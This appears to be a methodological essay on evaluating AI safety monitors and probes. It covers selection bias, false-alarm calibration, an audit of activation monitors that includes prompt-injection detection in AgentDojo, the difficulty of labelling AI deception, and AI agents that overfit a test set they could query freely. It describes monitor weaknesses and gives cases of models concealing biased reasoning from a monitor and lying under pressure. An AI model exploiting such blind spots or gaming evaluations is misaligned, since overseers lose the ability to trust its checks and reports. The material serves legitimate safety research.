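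Developers deploy the best prompt they found, though, not an average one. If that prompt really is better than the rest of the shortlist, this comparison counts its advantage as an error. For example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on Math with the default prompt. After tuning with DSPy on a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the highest score was 21.4% and the soft rule's reference was 19.3%, so the comparison marked the highest score as wrong about whether tuning helped. But when Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the average over ten splits was 21.1%, so tuning probably did help.

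The third column of the table reports this half-and-half method for all the combinations. The method picks a winner on some questions and scores it on others, so the winner's excess over the reference should mostly be a real advantage. Subtracting this excess from that of the highest score leaves 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows. This is a better estimate of the winner's curse here, though probably slightly too high, since choosing on half the questions tends to find a slightly worse prompt. Its size is plausible, because the earlier formula gives about 1.5 points for ten equally good prompts that disagree on 20% of 1,000 questions, and real differences between prompts would reduce this.

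The same subtraction suggests that random search was not much more prone to the winner's curse than DSPy. Random search's shortlists seem to have varied more in prompt quality, so the best prompt was further above the average.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues judge each method against its own target instead. The highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both gave the right direction in 165 of 176 combinations. This comparison probably makes the highest score look more accurate than it is. It treats the observed results as the whole population and redraws questions from them, so a prompt that scored well by luck on the real questions counts as truly good.

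A simulation in the same appendix avoids both problems by making every candidate equally good, so it doesn't matter which one a rule picks. With 500 items and a single candidate, the reported score was almost exactly right on average. With 50 candidates, the highest score was 4.29 points too high, and only 49% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Every interval that missed the true value was too high. The intervals were wider than they needed to be, but centred on the inflated score. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained the true value about 95% of the time.

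SIREN evaluates the shortlist from one completed search. A developer deciding whether to adopt a tuner would also want to know how well it does when run again. Nested cross-validation estimates this by setting aside a fifth of the questions, repeating the entire search on the rest, testing the result on the questions set aside, and doing the same for each other fifth. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 such searches with one model on Law. The tuner's prompts averaged 32.4% on the unseen questions, and SIREN's reports averaged 32.7%. These averages are close, but a related experiment compared one run's soft rule with the prompts from repeated tuning, and the interval for the difference was −3.0 to +1.9 points. The researchers had planned to test whether the two agreed to within 1 point, and the interval was too wide to show that.

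### Layers of a probe

Choosing a layer for a probe raises the same problem. The permutation test described earlier doesn't correct the winning layer's score, but choosing the layer on separate data gives a fairer score.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much a test score changes when the test data are also used to select the winner. They studied six neural networks that process EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They fitted a probe at each layer on three datasets, using each network with its trained weights and with random ones, which gave 36 cases. In each case, they compared the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data.

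Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191, on scales where 1 is perfect. Researchers use such peaks to argue that a middle layer holds information that the output layer has lost. In 9 of the 36 cases, the earlier layer chosen on test data scored higher than the output layer, but the one chosen on validation data scored clearly lower. For one network, the difference changed from 0.006 above the output layer to 0.139 below it.

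Another 11 peaks remained after rescoring. The largest, a lead of 0.202 over the output layer, was in a network the researchers had built. The same network with random weights had a similar peak of 0.183, so the lead was real but came mostly from the network's design rather than its training. Validation data can correct the choice of layer, but the researchers needed the comparison with random weights to find where the peak came from.

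Most of the drop occurred on one small dataset:

| Dataset | Test recordings | Average drop in the peak |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159, from four people | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152, from two people | 0.016 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 | 0.011 |

The APAVA recordings are five-second windows from only four people, so they carry less information than 159 independent items would.

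The drop probably overstates the inflation. It can't be negative, because no layer's test score can exceed the highest one. The layer with the highest test score may have scored well partly by chance, or the validation data, which had only 157 windows on APAVA, may have led to a poor choice of layer. Jeon and colleagues saw signs of the second problem. In two runs of the same comparison on APAVA, training appeared to improve one network's probe by 0.011 and by 0.104, because several layers had nearly the same validation score and a different one was selected in each run. Scoring both choices on a third dataset would separate the two causes.

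Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found much smaller gaps. The study's probes use a language model's activations to predict where it will guess the next piece of text badly, beyond what the model's own confidence reveals. Their score is a correlation, typically between 0.2 and 0.3 for models where the method works. Carmichael tried the layers with one random seed, trained seven new probes at each of the most promising few, and kept the layer with the highest average score. For 12 models, scores on a separate test set differed from validation scores by 4.3% on average, or about 0.01 on a correlation of 0.25. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236.

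Nine models scored lower on the test set and three scored higher. The gains and losses in the running example happen to split the same way, so a test that ignores the sizes of the changes gives the same p-value of about 0.15. The drops were larger than the rises, none of which exceeded 0.006, so selection may have inflated the original scores somewhat. But picking the highest-scoring layer couldn't have gained much from luck, because the three best layers of every model were within 0.015 of each other, and in some models within 0.001. Carmichael also notes that the test scores came from three probes per model instead of seven, which could explain the largest drop.

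### Small mathematics tests

Luck can affect scores much more on the competition problems that researchers use to measure mathematical reasoning. A common test is one year of the AIME, an American school competition. It has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examined how reproducible progress in this field is, and later papers have measured several kinds of noise separately.

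*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured the noise from a model's varying answers by generating 128 answers to each problem and dividing them into 16 groups of eight, each standing in for a normal evaluation. On the AIME and on a similar test of 83 problems, the groups' scores had a standard deviation of about 2 to 6 points. Generating more answers per problem reduces this noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 answers per problem and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on the AIME over three repeats. It treats differences of a point or less on that test as noise.

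Such repeats don't capture the uncertainty that comes from which problems happen to be in the test. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, says the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty and warns against using variation between seeds to judge whether two models differ. Suppose a model always solves half of all AIME-style problems and never solves the other half. Its score on a given 30-problem test will be the same every time, but the standard error from sampling 30 problems is about 9 percentage points.

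Training adds another kind of noise, because the same recipe with a different random seed produces a different model. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained models on their own most common answers and compared them with the original model on 175 problems. With the first seed, the model gained 20 problems and lost 11. With the second, it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third, it gained 18 and lost 24. A developer who had run only the first seed would have reported an improvement. Another method in the same study gained more problems than it lost with all three seeds, so the noise does not hide every effect.

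Adding more problems to the test does not reduce the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and scored the results on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 items. The variation between runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point sampling error expected for a benchmark of that size. This variation matters for a claim that one way of training monitors is better than another, but not for a company evaluating the single trained model it is about to deploy.

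Small gains appeared more consistently on larger tests in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), which compared training methods over five seeds. On the AIME and another small competition test, results varied between seeds by about as much as the gains. On six other mathematics tests, the gains had the same sign with every seed.

All this noise biases the reported score upward when researchers pick the highest-scoring checkpoint. *PreSO* (2026), which compares ways of training models to reason, has a table of each method's highest score over the checkpoints tested, with each score averaged over 12 answers per problem. If ten checkpoints are equally good and chance variation in the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it will be about 4.6 points too high. This excess mostly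 cancels when readers compare methods with the same number of checkpoints and similar noise, but not when they compare a trained model with the original, which has only one score. *PreSO* also reports its own method's average score at the final checkpoint over four seeds, which avoids this bias because nobody chose that checkpoint for its score.

Choosing the checkpoint on validation data removes the bias but may not produce a better model. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained small models with three seeds each and saved ten checkpoints per run. For one model, the checkpoints chosen on validation data averaged 52.5% on a 50-problem competition test, versus 47.5% for the last checkpoints. But the chosen checkpoints' scores had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across the three runs,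 so their average has a standard error of about 8 points, and the 5-point advantage could easily be luck.

On a test of 500 problems, the chosen checkpoints' scores had a standard deviation of 0.0. Test size must explain part of the contrast, but not all of it. The figure is surprisingly low, since three separately trained models would normally differ by at least a few problems.

### Why some winners lose more than others

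These differences depend mostly on how much the candidates really differ in quality and how much their scores differ by chance. Chang, Zhang and Wu's checkpoints lost nearly all of their 1.33-point lead because they barely differed in quality. The best prompts from random search kept most of their lead over the shortlist average because some of those prompts really were better. Carmichael's layers were also close in quality, but their scores were so similar that the winner's lead was small to begin with.

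Luck affects a winner's score more when there are few independent items, as on APAVA and the AIME. Scores can also drop on fresh data for reasons unrelated to selection, as with the new ImageNet images, which were harder. Scoring an unselected rival on the same fresh items helps to distinguish the effect of selection from that of harder items, since harder items should usually lower both scores.

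For the team with the monitor, this means running both version 1 and the chosen prompt on new transcripts. Suppose the team labels another 60. If the chosen prompt is no better than version 1, its expected lead falls to zero, and the chance of seeing a lead of 10 points or more falls from about a quarter to about 7%. But fresh transcripts remove only the bias from choosing among eight prompts. The team would still need about 620 of them to have a good chance of confirming a 5-point gain.

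## Audits of monitors and probes

Accuracy combines a monitor's missed misbehaviour and its false alarms into one number, but people deciding whether to rely on the monitor need to know how often it makes each error. The detection rate (true-positive rate) is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases it flags. Each rate is calculated from only part of the test set, so a large test set can still contain very few cases for estimating one of them.

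### Counting bad and harmless cases

If the true detection rate is about 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 60 bad cases, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 250. Misbehaviour is usually rare, and if it appears in one transcript in 100, a team would have to label about 6,000 random transcripts to find 60 bad ones.

Comparing two monitors takes more transcripts. To confirm a 5-point gain in the detection rate when the monitors disagree on 20% of transcripts with misbehaviour, the team in the running example needs 620 transcripts, the same number as for accuracy, but all of them must contain misbehaviour. If half of its new transcripts do, the team needs 1,240 in all, which also leaves enough harmless ones to compare false-alarm rates. If only 5% do, it needs 12,400.

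Most teams therefore collect or stage examples of misbehaviour. This is a sensible way to measure detection, but the resulting rate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour they included.

False alarms matter because harmless cases are so common. Suppose 1% of transcripts are bad, and a monitor detects 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 transcripts, it raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Reviewers can check only a limited number of alarms, so operators often set a maximum false-alarm rate first and then measure what share of bad transcripts the monitor detects within that limit.

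### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. A team that wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can run the monitor on m fresh harmless transcripts, called calibration transcripts, and use their highest score as the threshold.

The threshold might still be too low, because the m transcripts might all happen to have low scores. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless transcripts exceed. The threshold is too low only if every calibration transcript falls below that score, and the chance of this is 0.95^m. To be 95% confident in the limit, the team needs that chance to be at most 5%:

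0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 harmless transcripts, compared with 29 for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. The 299 matches the earlier figure for a monitor with no errors, because a threshold set at the highest harmless score produces no false alarms on those transcripts.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives this minimum for classifiers in general. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) applies it to factory inspection. With 150 normal samples, an inspector can certify a 2% limit on the false-alarm rate but has only 78% confidence in a 1% limit.

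A team with only the minimum of 59 harmless calibration transcripts will miss more misbehaviour than it would with a larger set. The highest of the 59 scores is usually a much stricter threshold than the limit requires, since on average only one new harmless transcript in 60 (1.7%) will exceed it. With more calibration transcripts, the team can use a lower score with the same confidence. For example, with 372 it can use the twelfth-highest score, which about 3.2% of harmless transcripts exceed on average.

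If 30 of the 60 transcripts in the running example are harmless, the team has one more than the minimum for a 10% limit and about half the minimum for a 5% limit. The team also used those transcripts to choose its prompt, so it would need fresh ones in any case.

### Rows and independent units

All these minimums are for numbers of independent units. A dataset of agent runs may have a row for every step the agent takes, but an operator's review workload usually depends on how many tasks are flagged, because a reviewer opens the whole task if any step raises an alarm.

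Suppose a harmless task has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the steps are independent, the chance that none raises an alarm is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the false-alarm rate per task is about 40%. With 20 steps, it is about 64%.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. The rate per task can range from 5%, if the steps always raise alarms together, to 50%, if no two ever do. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, derives these bounds and points out that testing more rows doesn't help locate the true rate between them, so alarms have to be counted by task.

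A team can calibrate on whole tasks by using the highest score in each task as the task's score. It then needs 59 harmless tasks to certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per task, or 590 steps if each task has ten. Calibrating on single steps would take almost as many. A 5% rate per task would require a rate of about 0.5% per step, and certifying that takes 585 steps, even under the doubtful assumption that steps in the same task are independent.

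### Why a high AUROC can go with poor detection

Researchers usually summarize a probe by its AUROC, which averages over every pair of a bad case and a harmless one. An operator who can flag at most 5% of harmless cases cares only about how bad cases compare with the highest-scoring harmless ones.

In an extreme case, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing at a low false-alarm rate. If 8% of harmless transcripts score higher than every bad one and the other 92% score lower than every bad one, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% is above the scores of all the bad transcripts, so the monitor detects none of them.

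Real probes show milder versions of this. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use tools, tested a probe for falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the bad runs with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. Because these false-alarm rates are per turn, a run with ten independent turns would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% rate.

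### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao audited activation probes in four settings and checked in each whether a good AUROC led to a usable alarm. In the table, "harmless" means that the event the monitor is meant to detect did not happen, even when that event is only a refusal or a failed task.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Independent unit | Harmless calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
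| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output | One security case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail a task in a web program | One task template | 23 |

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used only activations, and a joint monitor that combined them. In every setting except Models Under Pressure, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, which made it a strong baseline.

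Gao fitted the monitors on one group of units and set thresholds on another, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within limits of 5% and 10%. Gao then kept the thresholds fixed. For AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, Gao fixed the whole procedure before generating the test data, used each test set once and did not replace failed runs. The other two analyses also used fixed splits, but Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks, so these analyses provide weaker confirmation.

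The joint monitors gave these results:

| Setting | AUROC | Detected at 5% limit | False alarms at 5% limit | Detected at 10% limit | False alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

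#### Where activations helped

At the 5% limit, adding activations clearly improved detection in two settings. In Models Under Pressure, the joint monitor's detection rate was 26 points higher than the text monitor's, with a 95% interval of 15 to 43 points. In LASR, the gain was 11 points, with an interval of 8 to 14, and the joint monitor also raised about half as many false alarms. At the 10% limit, the gains fell to 8 points in Models Under Pressure, with an interval that included zero, and 4 points in LASR.

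The text monitor in Models Under Pressure used only word-based features, so a better one might have closed some of the gap. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the benchmark's official training data. When Gao removed them, the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points, with an interval of 5 to 12, so the overlap doesn't explain the gain.

Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits, and neither monitor reached it. That requirement was specific to this project, and another operator might accept 72%.

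More calibration data would probably help the monitor in Models Under Pressure more than the one in LASR. With only 69 harmless inputs for Models Under Pressure, Gao had to use the highest harmless score as the 5% threshold. The false-alarm rate of 0.7% suggests that this threshold was much stricter than necessary. LASR had 372 harmless requests, and a looser threshold without the 95% guarantee raised the activation monitor's detection only from 72% to 75%. The remaining misses came mostly from refusals that scored no higher than ordinary requests, so a better threshold estimate wouldn't fix them.

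#### AgentDojo: from 1,190 attempts to 38 bad cases

The AgentDojo test began with 1,190 attempts, ten for each of 119 cases. Of these, 1,165 finished, and 602 from 82 cases reached the point at which the monitor reads the activations. A case counted as harmless if at least one of its attempts was safe, and as bad if at least one was unsafe, so some cases counted as both. This gave 75 harmless cases and 38 bad ones. Gao had set a minimum of 40 bad cases in advance and did not add cases to reach it, so the paper labels the result as having insufficient support.

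At the 5% limit, the joint monitor detected one of the 38 bad cases, and the text and activation monitors detected two each. A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its detection rate is 7.6%, so even this small test rules out a useful detection rate at that threshold on cases like these.

The contrast between 0.92 and zero is a little less stark than it looks, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts whole cases, with thresholds based on the highest score among a case's safe attempts. Gao reports a by-case AUROC of only 0.80 for the main activation monitor. The averaging monitor also raised no false alarms at either limit, so its thresholds may have been stricter than necessary. But even at the 10% limit, it detected only four cases.

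The 10% thresholds failed in the opposite way for the main monitors. The activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors each did so on 15 (20.0%). Gao had enough calibration cases for this limit and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores. If the test cases had come from the same population, about four false alarms would be typical, and Gao calculates the chance of 14 or more as under 0.2%.

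The test cases must therefore have differed from the calibration cases in some way that raised the scores. The text monitor had the same problem, so it wasn't specific to activations. More calibration cases from the original population would only have given a more precise estimate of the same wrong threshold. The guarantee holds only if the monitor is later used on the same kind of harmless cases as those in the calibration set.

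The overall rates also did not show where alarms occurred. At the 5% limit, every detection came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on Slack tasks. The Slack rate is more relevant to a company that uses the agent mainly in Slack, although two false alarms are too few to estimate it well.

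Results also depended heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. When Gao repeated the analysis with only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated the thresholds, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%, or five of 14 bad cases. Ten attempts give a harmless case more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. Across ten analyses that each used one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%. An operator whose agent tries each task once can't use the ten-attempt figures to predict detection rates, and the single-attempt figures vary too much to replace them.

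#### ST-WebAgentBench: too few cases for any threshold

The ST-WebAgentBench test data had 2,237 rows from 173 runs, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless templates for calibration. A 10% limit requires at least 29 templates, and by the same formula, 23 could support a limit of about 12% at best. The procedure therefore set no finite threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm.

A monitor with no threshold never raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is zero. Gao reports this result as an abstention because it doesn't reflect anything the monitor learned. The activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874, which would have looked respectable on its own. Six more harmless templates would have allowed a 10% threshold, but how much the monitor would have detected at that threshold is unknown.

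#### Choosing a monitor by AUROC

Gao also trained a version of the LASR monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the version that worked better at that limit.

This is only an example, because Gao had already looked at the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%. The example still shows that monitors can rank differently by AUROC than at a chosen limit, so a developer who has a limit in mind should compare monitors at that limit.

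None of the four settings met Gao's conditions for the strongest claim, that the monitor works as an alarm. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general, because the settings are not a random sample and both tests planned in advance covered a single layer of one small model. The audit also didn't measure what reviews cost or whether acting on an alarm helps.

### When one or two cases decide the result

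Some papers report monitor results from very little data and clearly state this limitation. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) studied monitors that screen instructions for robots. They gave each of five kitchen tasks a harmless or a harmful reason, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly. One monitor was a probe on the robot model's activations.

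Karne and Balaji aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate, but they set each threshold using only 40 to 47 harmless instructions. One false alarm in 47 is 2.1%, so the threshold had to be the highest harmless score. Even if the instructions are independent, the formula above then gives an upper limit of 6% or 7% on the false-alarm rate. Karne and Balaji explain that the threshold depends on which harmless instruction scored highest, and call the resulting rates "indicative only". For one model, an unusually low threshold flagged six of the ten harmless instructions for a task, and they excluded that model from the comparison.

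Their probe also had a high AUROC but a low detection rate. On the bluntest requests to one robot model, its AUROC was about 0.97, but it flagged only 16% of them. Because the thresholds are so noisy, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the probe rather than the threshold.

Karne and Balaji also tested guards, which are language models that read the instruction itself, and reset their thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. They counted how often the robot completed a harmful task without the guard flagging the request. For one guard, on requests that stated the harm as a fact, this happened in 85% of runs when the threshold allowed one false alarm among the 71, and in 19% when it allowed two. Their 95% interval for the 85% figure accounts for uncertainty in the threshold and runs from 5% to 98%. An interval that treated the threshold as fixed would have been much narrower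 and misleading.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied how changes to a model's activations affect whether it makes harmful tool calls (requests to run an outside program). To choose the layer to change, they trained a probe at every layer to predict harmful calls and compared the probes on a validation set. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, that set contained 2,560 responses, but only two were unsafe, and both came from the same family of scenarios.

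The best layer's probe had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, which is the average of the share of unsafe responses it classified correctly (both of them) and the share of safe responses it classified correctly (about 94%). If it had missed one of the two unsafe responses, its balanced accuracy would have been about 72%. Its ordinary accuracy was 93.8%, lower than the 99.9% achieved by calling every response safe.

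Bonás and colleagues tried to measure the uncertainty by resampling the 11 scenario families 10,000 times. In 3,491 of the resamples, the only family with unsafe responses was missing, so they could not calculate a balanced accuracy. That is close to the expected 35%, which is the chance of never drawing a given family in 11 draws, (10/11)^11. Every other resample contained the same two unsafe responses, so a narrow interval from those would be weak evidence about unsafe responses in other scenarios.

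They state the problem in both the method description and the limitations, and they warn that the choice of layer is less reliable for this model. They also point out that the 800 responses in their final test come from 40 scenarios in 19 families, so they aren't 800 independent cases. Because the validation set is poor, the 96.9% is almost no evidence of how well the probe would detect unsafe calls. The poor validation set doesn't undermine the main experiment, which measured the effect of changing the chosen layer on separate scenarios and found a large one.

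### Deception and the problem of labels

More cases help only if their labels are right. Suppose a team tests a deception detector on transcripts labelled as deceptive, but in 90% of them the model was only role-playing. If the detector flags 90% of the role-play and 30% of the real deception, its measured detection rate will be about 84%. Ten times as many transcripts from the same source would narrow the confidence interval around 84%, but the detector would still flag only 30% of the real deception.

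Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Such a test requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and a transcript may not be enough to establish either.

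#### Why the labels are uncertain

Some behaviour misleads people without being planned, much as a stick insect misleads predators. Smith and colleagues mention a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model may have learned only to respond to the name.

A model that summarized loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalize. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may only have learned a habit of wording. To find out which, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

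Role-play causes another difficulty. The honesty benchmark MASK includes a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of its posture and steady voice. The benchmark's rules would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

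Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether prompts like these were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of real ones. This is suggestive, but as they acknowledge, asking the question may have led the models to notice that the scenarios were artificial.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a model the same question in a neutral setting and then under pressure, and label the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it kept to that identity under most questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but honest.

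#### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete:

- **Detecting known falsehoods.** Researchers can look for statements that the model believes to be false, without deciding whether it meant to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- **Using written reasoning as the label.** When a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But this method counts all unspoken deception as honest, and a detector tested this way may only be recognizing words about deception.
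- **Training a belief into the model.** Researchers can train a model on documents that present some claim as true, then study whether it lies about the claim. Sometimes the model adopts the belief and sometimes it doesn't, so they must check, with much the same methods as for any other belief.
- **Studying natural behaviour.** An agent's actions can contradict what it says, which is better evidence than two conflicting statements. But realistic settings offer more alternative explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them.
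- **Hoping that detectors generalize.** A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but showing that it works would require the labelled examples that are missing.

Detecting statements a model knows are false seems the most promising of these for now. Researchers can check what a model believes about many plain facts by asking in different ways and seeing whether the answers agree. The results would support a claim only about detecting falsehoods, not all deception, since a model can mislead someone without saying anything false. Smith and colleagues themselves don't consider the difficulties insurmountable.

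#### What happened with 200,000 examples

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this approach with about 200,000 labelled examples, far more than most teams could collect. The examples came from eight families of models in 12 settings. For many examples, the team recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, then checked whether the model contradicted it under pressure.

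Hopkins and colleagues then had another language model check the labels with full information about each case. About 25% of the labels changed, including 46% of those for one kind of flattery. This was partly because a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, and the first labelling method counted every change towards that opinion as a lie. The 25% measures disagreement between two labelling methods, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. The researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

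Detectors trained on half of the lie types reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Combining more training datasets didn't improve this. One proposed explanation is that the detectors learned surface features of each setting, such as agreeing with the user. A much larger model without special training reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about lies, although the doubts about the labels apply to that score too.

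Other researchers have found the same dependence on the type of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six kinds of transferred probe on four datasets of lies. The probes' average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. On a dataset where models denied knowing something they did know, most of the probes scored below 0.2, so they usually ranked lies as less suspicious than honest answers. New probes trained on half of each dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half. The activations evidently differed between lies and honest answers within each dataset, but not in the way the transferred probes had learned.

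Even within one dataset, a high AUROC for distinguishing instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive doesn't establish that a probe detects lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes trained to make this distinction, a kind that earlier researchers had used. On the model's own responses, these probes did not consistently score actual lies above honest answers. When the paper inserted responses that made no claim, and so could not be lies, the probes still identified which instruction the model had received.

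The problem is much smaller when the label describes something observable. In AgentDojo, software checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, so nobody has to decide what the agent intended. Similarly, in the running example, a person reading a transcript can usually confirm whether the agent used a password without permission. The team would have to establish new labels for all 60 transcripts before collecting more if it wanted its monitor to detect whether the agent meant to deceive someone.

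## A case of automated research on supervision methods

When people cannot label cases reliably, as with strategic deception, researchers can look for training methods that tolerate bad labels. In April 2026, researchers working with Anthropic had AI agents search for such methods. The agents reached a nearly perfect score on a test set they could query as often as they liked. Results on other data were mixed.

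### Performance gap recovered

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a capable model learns from the labels of a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this setup as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. An experiment needs three models:

1. The weak teacher is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
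2. The student is a larger model trained on the teacher's labels.
3. The fully supervised student is the same larger model trained on correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done.

All three take the same test, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the fully supervised student 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. On language tasks with a very weak teacher, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap with plain training, and nearly 80% with a method that encouraged confident predictions.

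PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. In the example, one more point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the student's PGR, but the same point would add 0.5 if the fully supervised student had scored only 62%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one student with a PGR of about 27. That student beat its teacher by only 2.21 points, but the fully supervised student had beaten the teacher by less than a tenth of a point.

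Calculating PGR also requires correct labels, which people would lack in the situation the setup simulates. Burns and colleagues used such labels many times while developing their methods, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

### Nine agents and one scoring service

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces and a shared forum. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The agents could not see the correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a scoring service, which returned a PGR.

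Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. The same would happen to the team in the running example if it revised its prompt for five days and checked every revision on the same 60 transcripts. Some of the chat test items came from different sources than the training data, but the agents' scores included those items too, so they were not held out either.

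In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. A seed can score best because it produced a better model or because that model's mistakes happened to fall outside the test items. Neither is an advantage of the method, since someone who ran it once would get an ordinary seed. Picking the best seed also requires correct labels, which, by assumption, nobody has in the weak-to-strong problem, so even a real gain from this selection would be unavailable to someone using the method for its intended purpose.

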